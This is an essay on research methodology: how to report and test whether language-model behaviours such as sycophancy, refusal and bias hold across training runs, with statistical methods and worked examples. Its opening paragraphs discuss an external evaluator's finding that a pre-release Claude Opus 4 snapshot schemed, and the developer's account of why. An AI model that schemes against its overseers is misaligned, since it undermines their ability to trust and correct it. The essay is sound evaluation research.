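Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the model describes its safety tests before release and responds to Apollo in a passage quoted in *Notes on Claude 4 System Card*, a LessWrong commentary. Anthropic had seen similar behavior in its own tests and attributed most, but not all, of it to a fault in the snapshot, which obeyed harmful instructions in its system prompt too readily. Anthropic had not yet fixed this fault when Apollo tested the model, and most of Apollo's tests involved system prompts. Quartz also reported that Apollo tested a version that predated the final version's mitigations.

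The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from the developer. A direct check would have required Apollo to rerun its tests on the released model. A remark in *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes Anthropic for not hiring Apollo again to do this, but gives no source. Without a repeat, Apollo's result can't show how much the released model schemes, and it is only weak evidence that the model doesn't, because Anthropic didn't attribute all of the behavior to the fault it fixed.

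The finding describes a checkpoint that was never released to the public, so citing it as a fact about "Claude Opus 4" is a mistake. It is still relevant because the checkpoint came from the same development process. It shows what that process could produce before the later fixes, and a developer who changes those fixes might see the behavior again.

### Identifying the checkpoint

Other researchers can interpret a finding only if they know which checkpoint it came from, and the model's name rarely identifies the checkpoint. One name on a site such as Hugging Face can cover dozens of saved versions, and a company may update the model behind a product without changing its name.

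| What to state | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| the exact version: file revision, training step or snapshot date | others need to test the same weights |
| how many tokens it had processed and which post-training stages it had completed | stances and persona vectors can change sharply at a single stage |
| what data it trained on last, if known | two checkpoints with equal scores can react differently to further training |
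| the prompt format, the system prompt and any filters around the model | a base model and an assistant may need different formats, and a fault may show up only with certain system prompts |
| which other checkpoints the researchers tested, and why they report this one | the most striking checkpoint of many is likely to be partly a product of chance |
| for a snapshot, whether anyone ran the same test on the released version | otherwise the finding applies only to the snapshot |

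Some of this information is available only from the developer. A researcher who can't get it should write that it is unknown, since a reader might otherwise assume that the model had finished its training.

If the sycophancy researcher had downloaded an Olmo 3 assistant, she might write: "We tested the 7-billion-weight Instruct model after its final reinforcement learning stage, at the revision listed below, in its own chat format and without a system prompt. It gave up a correct answer in 40 percent of cases. On the same questions, the checkpoint from just before reinforcement learning did so in 39 percent of cases, and the checkpoint from just before preference optimization in 31 percent." These figures are invented, but a reader could tell from them that most of the change in this run came during preference optimization.

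## Testing an effect across runs and deciding how many to train

Suppose the sycophancy researcher has several independent runs of one recipe and a thousand questions that every run answers correctly. She objects to each answer several times and records the results in a table with a row for each run and a column for each question. Each entry is the percentage of objections after which that run abandoned its correct answer to that question. The average of the table is her estimate for the recipe. She has to treat both the runs and the questions as samples when she computes its error bar.

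### Three sources of uncertainty

Statisticians describe a table like this by writing each entry as a sum:

y = mean + run effect + item effect + remainder

The mean is the recipe's average over all the runs it could produce and all questions of the same kind. The run effect is how much more sycophantic one run is than a typical run, and the item effect is how much more readily models from this recipe give in on one question than on a typical question. The remainder is everything else, including chance in which answers were sampled and any tendency of one run to give in unusually often on one question. If two runs have the same average but give in more often on different questions, they differ only in their remainders.

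Owen (2007), in *The pigeonhole bootstrap*, works out how uncertain the average is under this model. For a complete table with R runs and I items, the result is:

variance of the average = s_run²/R + s_item²/I + s_rem²/(R × I)

Here s_run, s_item and s_rem are the standard deviations of the three effects. A run's effect is in every entry of its row, so asking that run more questions can't average it out.

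Suppose the standard deviations are 3 points for runs, 40 for items and 20 for the remainder. The item figure is large because models may almost always defend some answers and almost never defend others. With one run and 1,000 items, the variance is 9 + 1,600/1,000 + 400/1,000 = 11, so the standard error is 3.3 points. Resampling only the items would give a standard error of 1.4 points, the square root of (1,600 + 400)/1,000 = 2. This misses the run effect, which raises or lowers the scores on all items in that run equally.

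| Runs | Standard error with 1,000 items | Standard error with 100,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 25 | 1.4 | 0.6 |

With only one run, testing on a hundred times as many items barely improves the estimate. Ten runs with 1,000 items each give a much better estimate than one run with 100,000 items, with a tenth as many results in total. After about six runs, though, items add more uncertainty to the estimate than runs do, so it makes more sense to write new questions than to train new models.

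If she only wants to know how the recipe does on these particular questions, perhaps because they form a standard test, she can drop the item term. Ten runs then give a standard error of about 1.0 instead of 1.6.

Treating the 10,000 entries from ten runs as 10,000 independent observations would understate the standard error, giving 0.45 instead of 1.6. In an example from *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (Owen and Eckles, 2011) with 100 million Netflix film ratings, the same mistake understates the variance due to differences between films by a factor of about 56,000.

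The researcher can estimate the three standard deviations from the table. She subtracts the row average and the column average from each entry and adds back the overall average. The values left over estimate the remainder. To get s_run², she subtracts s_rem²/I from the variance of the run averages, as she would with nested runs. For items, she subtracts s_rem²/R from the variance of the item averages.

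### The Multi-Bootstrap

A *bootstrap* estimates uncertainty by treating the sample as a stand-in for the population. A researcher draws new samples from her own data, with replacement, and looks at how much the result changes from one draw to the next. Sellam and colleagues designed the *Multi-Bootstrap* for the MultiBERTs. It redraws both the runs and the items:

```
table = one row per run, one column per item
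repeat 10,000 times:
    rows = draw as many runs as there are, with replacement
    cols = draw as many items as there are, with replacement
    save the average of table[rows, cols]
interval = 2.5th to 97.5th percentile of the saved averages
```

One draw from ten runs might include run 4 three times and leave out run 7. Each drawn run keeps all its entries, so its run effect carries over into the new table. If the researcher has post-trained each base model several times, she first averages over the post-training runs, then redraws only the base models.

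To test whether a treatment raises a score, the researcher records the treated models' score minus the untreated models' score in each draw. The p-value is the fraction of draws in which this difference is negative. The test is one-sided, so it suits cases where the researcher predicted the direction of the effect in advance.

Sellam and colleagues describe three designs:

| Design | When it applies | What to redraw |
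|---|---|---|
| fixed baseline | there is only one model or one published number to compare with, such as human accuracy | the recipe's runs and the items, to see where the baseline falls |
| paired | both versions of a model come from the same base model | one set of runs and one set of items, used for both versions |
| unpaired | the two recipes have separate pretraining runs | runs separately for each recipe, but the same items for both |

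When the baseline is a single fixed model, such as the original BERT, the interval accounts for run-to-run variation only in the recipe with several runs. The unpaired design assumes that the chance errors of the two recipes are uncorrelated. If they are positively correlated, the interval is a little too wide, which makes a false finding of a difference less likely.

### What the method assumes

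The Multi-Bootstrap assumes that the runs are independent draws from the training recipe and that the test items are independent draws from a larger pool. Thirty checkpoints of one run therefore count as one run, and a developer's best three of ten attempts aren't a random sample of the recipe's runs. When redrawing the items, the researcher should keep related questions, such as ten rewordings of one prompt, together as a group.

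Sellam and colleagues proved that the method converges to the right answer as the numbers of runs and items both grow, but they did not establish how quickly. Their proof covers only scores that are averages over items, although they expect it to extend to other scores that behave like averages in large samples.

The result is approximate even with plenty of data. Owen cites a proof by Peter McCullagh that no bootstrap can be exact for a table whose rows and columns are both samples. Redrawing rows and columns separately counts the remainder about three times, so the estimated variance is at worst three times too large, when the remainder dominates. Owen and Eckles consider this far more acceptable than the error from treating all entries as independent. In the ten-run example, the remainder contributes only 0.04 to a total variance of 2.54, so counting it three times makes almost no difference.

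### Intervals from three or five runs

Having few runs causes a worse problem in the opposite direction. *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (2014) explains that the spread of resampled averages is too small by a factor of √((n − 1)/n), where n is the sample size. The part of the spread that comes from runs is therefore about 5 percent too small with ten runs and about 18 percent too small with three. With one run, the Multi-Bootstrap would pick that run every time and return the same 1.4 points as resampling the items alone.

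Having few runs also makes the percentile interval too narrow. If a researcher has three runs and redraws only the runs, the chance of drawing the lowest one three times is 1 in 27, or 3.7 percent. This is more than 2.5 percent, so the lower end of her 95 percent interval is the lowest run, and likewise the upper end is the highest. Each run is about equally likely to fall above or below the recipe's true average, so all three fall on the same side, and the interval misses the average, about 25 percent of the time instead of the intended 5 percent. By the figures in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, which assume normally distributed data, it would miss about 15 percent of the time with five runs, 10 percent with ten and 7 percent with twenty.

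Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, trained two groups of five runs with the same reinforcement learning algorithm to control a simulated running robot. Both a bootstrap and a standard test showed a significant difference between the groups. The researchers then repeatedly compared two random groups drawn from 42 runs of one algorithm. With fewer than ten runs per group, the bootstrap showed a difference about 10 percent of the time. They recommend against bootstrapping over fewer than 20 runs.

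The usual alternative is a *t-interval*. The researcher averages each run over all the items, which gives one score per run, and calculates:

mean ± t × s/√n

Here s is the standard deviation of the run scores and n is the number of runs. The multiplier t accounts for s being a rough estimate. For a 95 percent interval, t is 4.30 with three runs, 2.78 with five, 2.26 with ten and 2.06 with 25. If three runs score 37, 40 and 43, the bootstrap over runs gives an interval from 37 to 43, while the t-interval extends from about 32.5 to 47.5. The t-interval is much wider, but it better reflects the uncertainty from only three runs.

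For two recipes with separate runs, Colas and colleagues recommend Welch's t-test, which allows the recipes to have different spreads:

t = (mean₁ − mean₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

In their comparison of one algorithm with itself, this test reported false differences only slightly more than 5 percent of the time.

Both t methods treat the items as fixed, because every run answered the same ones. To generalize to new items as well as new runs, the researcher has to add the variance due to items, which would widen the interval in the three-run example only to about 32 to 48. Both methods also assume that run scores are roughly bell-shaped, so they don't suit fine-tuning runs that fall into two distinct groups.

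A reasonable compromise is to use the Multi-Bootstrap with 20 or more runs and a t-interval with fewer. With 10 to 20 runs, it makes sense to calculate both and to be wary of any conclusion that holds under only one of them.

### An experiment on gender bias

The MultiBERTs experiment on pronouns is a good test of these methods because it uses both the paired and the unpaired design. Sellam and colleagues trained five pronoun systems on each of the 25 pretraining runs. Accuracy stayed near 62.6 percent, while the bias correlation ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7. When the bias correlation was averaged over the five systems for each run, the 25 averages had a standard deviation of 0.11. If the pretraining run had made no difference, chance in training the pronoun systems would have produced a standard deviation of only 0.05.

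The researchers tested whether *counterfactual data augmentation* reduces the bias. This method swaps "he" and "she" at random in some of the training text, so that the model sees male nurses and female doctors more often. In one test, they continued pretraining each of the 25 finished models on the altered text for 50,000 steps, or 2.5 percent of the length of the original training. In the other, they pretrained 25 new models from scratch on the altered text.

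The first comparison is paired because each treated model has an untreated counterpart from the same seed. Bias scores ranged from about 0.0 to 0.4 after the extra training. This overlaps with the range before the extra training, but the score fell for most seeds.

| | Accuracy | Bias correlation |
|---|---|---|
| original models | 0.626 | 0.423 |
| after further training on altered text | 0.623 | 0.261 |
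| difference | −0.004 | −0.162 |
| p-value | 0.210 | 0.001 |

The extra training lowered the bias by 0.162 without a detectable loss of accuracy. This is solid evidence that the remedy works for the BERT recipe, at least by this measure of bias. The exact p-value deserves less weight, because Sellam and colleagues used 1,000 draws, so 0.001 means that a single draw went the wrong way. *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* recommends at least 10,000 draws, which take little compute once the models have answered the questions.

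The second comparison tests whether full retraining does better than the short treatment. The fully retrained models have no matching models to pair with, so the team used the unpaired design. They also repeated the analysis twice, first resampling only the seeds and then only the 60 occupations in the test.

| What they redrew | Short treatment | Full retraining | Difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
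| seeds and occupations | 0.256 | 0.192 | −0.064 | 0.132 |
| seeds only | 0.264 | 0.194 | −0.070 | 0.005 |
| occupations only | 0.259 | 0.193 | −0.067 | 0.053 |

The evidence that full retraining is better is weak when both seeds and occupations are counted as samples. Counting only the seeds would show a clear advantage, and counting only the occupations would give a borderline result. The Multi-Bootstrap may overstate the uncertainty somewhat because it counts the remainder three times. But even a perfect method could hardly get below the 0.053 from occupations alone, because it would also have to include the uncertainty from the seeds.

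The three p-values also suggest roughly how to improve the experiment. If the differences follow a bell curve, a p-value of 0.005 implies a standard error of about 0.027 from the seeds, and 0.053 implies about 0.041 from the occupations. The occupations therefore contribute more than twice as much variance as the seeds. A team that wanted to settle the question should write sentences for more occupations before using another 43,000 TPU-hours on 25 more pretraining runs.

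The comparison has another weakness that no test can fix. The retrained BERT models had to fill in up to 20 hidden words per passage instead of 80. Full retraining therefore changed two things at once, and a difference in bias could come from either.

### How many runs to train

A researcher planning an experiment has to decide how small a difference between two recipes she wants to detect. Call this difference d, and let s be the standard deviation of scores between runs of one recipe. If she trains n runs of each recipe, the difference between their average scores has a standard error of s × √(2/n).

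A two-sided test at the 5 percent level reports a difference when the measured gap is larger than 1.96 standard errors. But if the true gap were exactly that size, chance would push the measured gap below the threshold half the time. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting it, the true gap has to be larger by another 0.84 standard errors, or 2.8 in all. Setting d equal to 2.8 × s × √(2/n) and solving for n gives:

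runs per recipe ≈ 16 × s²/d²

| Difference to detect, when s is 3 points | Runs per recipe |
|---|---|
| 5 points | 6 |
| 3 points | 16 |
| 2 points | 36 |
| 1 point | 144 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many runs. When the rule gives fewer than about 20 runs, it is wise to add one per recipe, because the rule ignores the extra uncertainty in estimating s from so few runs. The rule also covers only the items in the test, so a researcher who wants to generalize to other items may need more test items too, as in the gender bias experiment.

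Most existing sets of runs are small by this standard. Average refusal had a standard deviation of about 3.4 points across assistants from one DataDecide data recipe. Detecting a gap of 3.5 points between two recipes would therefore take about 16 independently pretrained assistants from each, but DataDecide has only three per recipe. With three, a researcher can reliably detect only differences of at least about three times s.

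The hardest part is estimating s, the standard deviation across runs, before the experiment. A published figure for a similar recipe and the same kind of trait is a good start. Otherwise, a researcher can run a small pilot, but the estimate may be misleading. Colas and colleagues simulated a case in which the true difference was 0.9 standard deviations and a one-sided test needed 17 runs per group. The standard deviation of five runs can easily come out 40 percent too low, and a researcher who trusted it would plan only seven runs per group. Colas and colleagues advise using at least 20 runs in the pilot and then training more than the calculated number. This is realistic for fine-tuning but not for pretraining, where researchers will usually have to take s from someone else's runs and also calculate the number of runs needed for a pessimistic value of s.

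For accuracy on two-option questions, a single run can give a minimum value for s, the standard deviation between runs. Across 511 image classification tasks, Jordan found that the variance of test accuracy between runs closely matched the error rate divided by twice the number of test items. A model that gets 30 percent of 1,000 items wrong would then have a standard deviation of at least about 1.2 points. Any real difference in quality between runs would add to this. The formula requires each question to have a right answer, so it can't be used for a disposition like sycophancy.

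The researcher should fix the number of runs before she sees the results. If she keeps adding runs and stops as soon as the p-value falls below 0.05, then even when there is no real difference, she will find one much more than 5 percent of the time. Testing several traits also raises the false positive rate. Colas and colleagues suggest the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5 percent threshold by the number of tests. With ten traits, the 16 in the rule for the number of runs becomes about 27.

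### Why pairing on the base model saves runs

If the treatment happens in post-training, the researcher can post-train the same base models with and without it and compare the results pair by pair. Suppose she post-trains each of four base models twice, once with her usual recipe and once with a new one meant to reduce sycophancy. The scores are invented percentages.

| Base model | Usual recipe | New recipe | Difference |
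|---|---|---|---|
| A | 32 | 30 | −2 |
| B | 42 | 35 | −7 |
| C | 37 | 31 | −6 |
| D | 45 | 40 | −5 |
| average | 39 | 34 | −5 |

The eight models form four pairs. The two models in each pair share a base model, so if one has a high score, the other does too. The four differences within pairs average 5 points with a standard deviation of 2.2, so the average has a standard error of 1.1, and a paired t-test gives a p-value of about 0.02. If the eight models were unrelated, the standard error would be 3.7, and a 5-point difference could easily be chance.

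Subtracting one twin from the other removes whatever the base model contributes to both. The number of base models needed is then:

pairs ≈ 8 × s_d²/d²

Here s_d is the standard deviation of the differences. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends estimating it from a pilot of about ten seeds. In the example, detecting a 5-point difference with an unpaired experiment would take about 17 models per recipe, each from a separate base model. The paired formula gives about two base models, and the correction for small samples raises this to four.

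The saving from pairing depends on how strongly the scores of twins correlate. If the correlation is ρ and both recipes have the same spread, the paired formula equals 16 × s²/d² × (1 − ρ). In the refusal experiment, the base model accounted for 32 of the 51 parts of variance within a data recipe, which implies a correlation of about 0.63. Pairing would then reduce the number of models per recipe by almost two thirds, provided the treatment works about equally well on every base model. If it doesn't, the differences between twins vary more and the saving shrinks.

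A shorter treatment during pretraining can be paired in the same way, as in the gender bias experiment. Sellam and colleagues also paired five MultiBERTs runs with themselves, comparing each run at one million steps with the same run at two million. On a test of whether one sentence implies another, longer training raised accuracy by 0.7 points, with a p-value below 0.001. On a smaller test of the same skill, it raised accuracy by 1.1 points, but with a p-value of 0.14. The first result is probably real, but its p-value looks too small for five runs, because all five would improve by luck 1 time in 32, or about 3 percent, even if longer training made no difference.

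Pairing helps only when the two models share trained weights. In the refusal experiments, a shared seed did little to make finished models alike, so giving two pretraining recipes the same list of seeds probably helps little. A researcher who changes something at the start of pretraining should plan for as many runs as an unpaired comparison needs.

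## Judging a finding that comes from one run

Most published findings about a model's behavior come from a single run, and readers usually can't train another. They can still estimate what a second run would reproduce by looking at findings that researchers have tested in several runs. Some parts of those findings carried over between runs much better than others, so it helps to separate an effect's direction, size and item-level pattern. Suppose preference optimization raises the share of right answers that a model abandons from 31 to 39 percent. The direction is up, the size is 8 percentage points, and the item-level pattern is the list of answers that the model abandons now but didn't before.

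### Direction

When an effect is large, its direction tends to hold in other training runs. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) gave Pythia models sentence openings such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". Early in pretraining, the models do worse than chance at choosing between the two names. At step 2,000, the original model with 160 million weights preferred the right name on only 32 percent of prompts, though it later got nearly all of them right. Its error on ordinary text fell steadily meanwhile, so a developer tracking only that error would have missed the period of below-chance performance.

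Dahiya and Blondin then tested nine PolyPythias runs of the same size. Three used a new seed, three used a new data order, and three used new starting weights. Accuracy fell below 50 percent in all nine, with a mean of 27.7 percent at the lowest point. Because all nine runs showed the dip, we can be 95 percent confident that at least 72 percent of such runs would show it.

Fine-tuning can also change a behavior so much that the seed hardly matters. Before Kirouane and Petrocheilos fine-tuned their models, none of 1,000 reasoning texts responding to Greek questions was in Greek. Afterward, the models from three runs that differed only in seed all reasoned in Greek, while other results varied widely.

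| Seed | Average score | Logic score | Answers missing the requested final line | Greek share of the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 10% | 100% |
| 43 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 41% | 100% |
| 44 | 76.4 | 54.0 | 3% | 100% |

The agreement in the last column is perfect partly because a share can't exceed 100 percent. The length of the reasoning has no such limit, yet it varied only from 132 to 152 words.

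Small effects are less dependable. In *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, Han (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model on 519 answers so that it would write short, plain responses instead of long bulleted ones. Han then tested it on 8,139 questions about social groups, which the training didn't target. The questions don't contain enough information to answer, so the right response is "unknown", but the original model picked a person or group 18.6 percent of the time. Han also trained models on three other versions of the 519 answers, with three seeds each. The table shows the change in how often each model picked a person or group, in percentage points.

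| Answers used for training | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| original long answers | −1.4 | −1.6 | −1.6 |
| original answers, cut short | −0.6 | 0.0 | −0.9 |
| rewritten in a short, plain style | +1.3 | +0.5 | +0.7 |
| short, but keeping hedges and questions | −0.6 | +1.7 | −2.5 |

All three runs with the plain style moved up. That is weak evidence on its own, because three runs of a treatment with no average effect would all move in the same direction one time in four. The evidence is stronger when these runs are compared with the three runs on the original long answers, which all moved down. Welch's t-test on the two groups gives a p-value of about 0.01.

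In the last row, the direction of the change depends on the seed. A team that trained on those answers only once could have reported a rise of 1.7 points or a fall of 2.5, and a second run might well have contradicted either result. They could not have predicted this from the first three rows, where results differed by less than a point between seeds.

### Size

The size of an effect often varies between runs even when its direction stays the same. In the nine PolyPythias runs, accuracy at the lowest point ranged from 14.7 to 36.3 percent, with a standard deviation of about 7 points. In Han's three plain-style runs, the share of all ambiguous questions that the model answered with a stereotype rose by 1.24, 0.57 and 0.66 points, so the largest increase was 2.2 times the smallest. The intervals for the two smaller increases included zero when Han resampled the question templates.

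Even when an effect has the same direction in every run, differences in its size can change the conclusion. Dahiya and Blondin tested whether the repeated name caused the error by replacing the second "John" with a third name. This shifted the preference toward the right name in all nine runs, by 0.58 to 1.51 in the model's raw scores. In five runs, the model then preferred the right name on average, but in the other four it still preferred the wrong one. A researcher with one run could have concluded that repetition explains all of the error or only part of it, depending on the run.

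In the Greek study, the 7.7-point gap between seeds was larger than the effect of any change to the data or recipe. Kirouane and Petrocheilos had selected 15,607 training examples for the quality of their reasoning, but training on the same number of random examples gave a score of 69.0, against 69.5 for the selected ones. After they saw how much the seed mattered, they withdrew five conclusions they had already written down. The one recipe effect they kept was a 6.9-point drop in accuracy from a second phase of training on ordinary instructions. This drop is smaller than the gap between seeds, but they estimated it from 15 separately trained models instead of a single pair.

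### Item-level pattern

The pattern of failures across prompts is the part of a finding least likely to carry over to another run. For example, two pretraining runs of the same recipe can have similar average refusal rates but fail on noticeably different prompts. Findings about which part of the network produces a behavior may also fail to carry over.

Rivière and Trott (2025) studied how Pythia models tell apart the meanings of a word such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb" in *Start Making Sense(s)*. They looked for attention heads, the units that determine which earlier words a model draws on, that link "lamb" to the word before it. In the original 14-million-weight model, the strongest of these heads was in the third layer. When they repeated the search in nine more training runs, the ability to tell the meanings apart appeared at about the same time in each, and attention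 changed most between training steps 1,000 and 2,000. But the strongest head was in the third layer in only about half of the runs, and in the fourth layer in the others.

This ability seems to develop around step 1,000 across runs of the same recipe, but the third layer is responsible for it in only some of them. Rivière and Trott also showed that disabling the heads they had found in the original model hurt its performance, but they didn't repeat that experiment on the other nine runs.

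Dahiya and Blondin found a similar mix in two of Stanford's GPT-2 runs. In both, the model became sensitive to repeated names before it developed an attention head that lowers the repeated name's score, but the head was a different one in each run.

Coarser descriptions of a network's internals are more consistent across seeds. Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, mapped how the heads of a 3-million-weight model respond to different kinds of token, such as word endings and numbers. The maps from four seeds had much the same layout. Most of that comparison is visual, though, and it covers broad categories of token rather than single heads.

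### What one run supports

One run shows that a recipe can produce a behavior, but not how often it does so or how strong the behavior usually is. If that run has a trait, the 95 percent lower confidence limit on the share of the recipe's runs that have it is 5 percent. If that run lacks the trait, the upper limit is 95 percent.

A single run can be enough to show that a behavior is possible. For example, one misaligned model disproves the claim that a fine-tuning recipe is always safe, provided the test measured misalignment correctly. One well-behaved model is much weaker evidence that the recipe is safe.

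One run can also indicate the direction of an effect if the reader knows roughly how much that effect varies between runs. Suppose the effect in the one run is x and its standard deviation across runs is s. Both this run and the next will miss the recipe's true effect by chance, so the difference between their results has a standard deviation of s√2. If effects follow a bell curve, then:

chance that the next run agrees in direction ≈ Φ(x / (s√2))

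Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

| Effect in the one run, compared with s | Chance that the next run agrees |
|---|---|
| half as large | 64% |
| equal | 76% |
| twice as large | 92% |
| three times as large | 98% |

Two recipes in the Greek study differed by 3.2 points. The standard deviation between seeds was 4.4 points, so the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 6.2 points, about twice the observed difference. A repeat would show a difference in the same direction only about 64 percent of the time. The switch to Greek reasoning was so much larger than any difference between seeds that a repeat would almost certainly show it too.

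The formula assumes that the reader has no other reason to expect an effect and that nobody picked the result for being striking. It also requires a good value for s, which can be hard to get from another experiment. In Han's experiment, the standard deviation across seeds was 0.12 points for the original answers and 2.1 for the answers that kept their hedges, even with the same model, prompts and training settings. A careful reader would try both a typical and a pessimistic value for s.

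### Cheaper substitutes for more runs

A researcher who can't afford to repeat all of training might repeat only the post-training, as Han and the Greek team did. This suits a claim about fine-tuning one particular base model. But for behaviors that depend mostly on the pretraining run, such as which harmful prompts a model refuses, repeating only the post-training would make a finding look more stable than it is.

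Another option is to run the recipe several times at a much smaller size. Heineman and colleagues tested how well this works on DataDecide's 25 pretraining collections by checking how often pairs of collections came out in the same order for models with 150 million weights as for models with a billion. Guessing would give the same order 50 percent of the time.

| Test | Same order, usual scoring | Same order, scoring by the probability of the right answer |
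|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 89% | 92% |
| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | 74% | 95% |
| SocialIQA (social situations) | 55% | 80% |
| Minerva MATH (mathematics problems) | 51% | 90% |

With the usual scoring, small models were a good guide on the exam questions but useless on the mathematics problems, which they could hardly solve. They would probably also be useless as a guide to a disposition they barely have.

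Small reruns may also reproduce a behavior without its mechanism. The dip that Dahiya and Blondin found in nine small runs also appeared in single Pythia models of up to 12 billion weights, so the small runs predicted its direction correctly. But when Rivière and Trott inserted "kind of" before "lamb" or changed the part of speech, most of the attention heads they studied in a model with 14 million weights stopped tracking the informative word, while several in a model with 410 million weights kept tracking it.

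The cheapest substitute needs no new training at all. A researcher can test the last several checkpoints of her one run and see how much the score moves. To make tests comparable, Heineman and colleagues divided the standard deviation of those scores by their average:

relative spread = standard deviation of the last n checkpoints / their mean

The late checkpoints of a single run can show which tests are noisy. Across tests, the relative spread of scores among those checkpoints accounts for most of the differences in how much scores vary between runs (R² = 0.82 when runs differ in starting weights and 0.86 when they differ in data order). On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, one model's scores varied by 1.7 points over its last 30 checkpoints, so a one-point difference between two models on that test is weak evidence that one is better.

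R² can be high even when the two spreads differ in size. If runs always differed three times as much as checkpoints did, R² would still be 1, and a researcher who used the checkpoint spread as her error bar would make it three times too small. She could estimate the ratio from the twenty runs that Heineman and colleagues released, but it might differ for her training recipe.

Nobody has shown that, for dispositions, variation among the late checkpoints of one run predicts variation between runs, and there are two reasons to doubt it. Some dispositions split runs into two kinds, and the late checkpoints of one run would probably all be of the same kind, so they would barely differ even if the next run behaved very differently. Dividing the variation by the mean also works badly for rare behaviors. If a model gives harmful answers 0.5 percent of the time, a tiny absolute change looks large.

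### When the released model is the best of several

A developer may train several runs and release the one with the highest score, which is then not a typical product of the recipe. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of three runs will on average score 0.85 standard deviations above the recipe's mean, the best of five 1.16, and the best of ten 1.54. In the Greek study, the best of the three seeds scored 2.6 points above their average, so releasing only that model and its score would have made the recipe look noticeably better than it was.

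Part of the best-scoring run's lead is luck with the particular test questions, and testing it on new questions removes that part. Dahiya and Blondin took a similar precaution with checkpoints. They picked the checkpoint with the lowest accuracy on one set of names and measured its accuracy on another, because using the same names for both could have exaggerated the dip. However, new questions don't remove any real advantage the chosen run has over the others, so an accurate score for the released model can still be higher than the recipe typically produces.

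Picking a run for one quality can also shift its other traits. If the trait and the selection score have a correlation of ρ across runs, the expected shift is:

shift in the trait = ρ × e × s

Here s is the trait's standard deviation across runs, and e is the winner's expected lead from the figures above. Suppose a developer trains ten runs and releases the one that users rate highest. If more sycophantic runs tend to get better ratings (ρ = 0.5) and sycophancy has a standard deviation of 5 points across runs, the released model will on average be nearly 4 points more sycophantic than the recipe's mean. If ratings and sycophancy are unrelated, its expected sycophancy is the recipe's mean. In the Greek study, the seed with the best score left out the requested final line least often, in 3 percent of answers against an average of 18 percent.

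A developer who selects runs for safety can release a model that is less likely to be misaligned than a random run of the same recipe. Suppose 30 percent of a recipe's runs are misaligned, and a safety test catches nine in ten of those and passes every good run. If the developer releases the first run that passes, there is about a 4 percent chance that it is misaligned. Someone who repeats the recipe without the test has a 30 percent chance of getting a misaligned model.

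### Closed frontier models

These problems are worse for the most capable commercial models. Their developers rarely publish results from repeated runs, and outsiders usually don't know how many runs there were, how the developer chose among them, or which versions share a pretraining run.

Outsiders can still make solid claims about the checkpoint they test if they ask it enough questions. They should record the date and version, because a model's behavior can change when a company changes how it serves the model, even if the training stays the same. Han compressed one model's weights in two ways. One compressed version answered 3.1 percentage points more of the ambiguous questions than the uncompressed model, and the other answered about as many. The 3.1-point difference is larger than the effect of the style training in any of Han's three runs.

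Claims about the training recipe are much harder to support from one run. If a new version of a commercial model is less sycophantic, the cause could be the change in training, chance differences between runs, or selection among runs. The public sets of repeated pretraining runs stop at models with a billion weights, so they give only a rough idea of how large the chance differences could be. A very large change is good evidence of the direction of the recipe's effect, but a change of two or three points isn't, no matter how many questions the testers asked.

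Finding the same trait in several versions of a model adds evidence only if the versions are independent. Three successive releases may all come from one pretraining run, and a trait they inherited from that run is only one observation. Models from different companies are better evidence for a claim about a family of training recipes, though companies may also train on similar data.

It makes sense to trust new tests more than well-known ones. A developer may have adjusted the training or tried different runs until the model did well on a public safety test, in which case a good result is weak evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere. Questions the developer has never seen avoid that problem, though we can't learn from them what another run would do.

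Some companies let customers fine-tune their models, so outsiders can repeat part of the training by fine-tuning several copies with different seeds and comparing them. The developer could help most by reporting how many runs it trained, how it chose among them and how each scored on the main safety tests. It could do this without releasing any weights.

### A checklist for one published claim

One of Han's results is a good test case because it concerns a disposition and comes from very few runs. After the style training, Han trained the model on 2,757 pairs of better and worse answers to make it safer on social questions. Han reports that this stage made the model abstain much more often, by saying "unknown" to the ambiguous questions, and that the share it answered fell by about 11 points from the original 18.6 percent.

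| Question to ask | Answer for this claim |
|---|---|
| Is the claim about a checkpoint, a recipe or a family of recipes? | A recipe: this safety training, applied to this style-tuned model. |
| How many independent runs are there, and where do they diverge? | One run for each of two orders of the last stages, all from one pretrained model. |
| How large is the effect compared with the spread between runs? | About 11 points. The widest gap between Han's seeds on the same measure was 4.2 points, though that was for style training. |
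| Did the training target the behavior? | Yes. Han based the training scenarios on the same categories of social group as the test, but kept the test questions out of them. |
| Could the measurement explain the effect? | Hardly. Han couldn't score 148 of the safety-trained model's answers, but even if all of them had named a person or group, the drop would still be about 9 points. |
| Did anyone choose this run from several? | Han trained each order once. The style stage was a second attempt, because the first dataset barely changed the model. |
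| Does the wording claim a direction, a size or a pattern? | "Sharply raised" claims a direction and a rough size. |

Running the training in both orders partly repeats the experiment. In the other order, the model first learned to include required warnings in financial advice, and the share of ambiguous questions it answered fell by about 6 points. Safety training then lowered that share by about 9 more points. The two rounds of safety training started from different models and gave similar results, so the finding is less likely to be a fluke.

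A careful reader could therefore write: "In two training runs from one base model, this safety training reduced how often the model answered questions it should have declined, by about 10 percentage points. Another run would very probably reduce it too, but perhaps by a different amount." She shouldn't say which questions the next run would decline, or that safety training has this effect on other models. The safety stage takes only 345 training steps, so repeating it with several new seeds would take little compute and would show how much the size of the effect varies.
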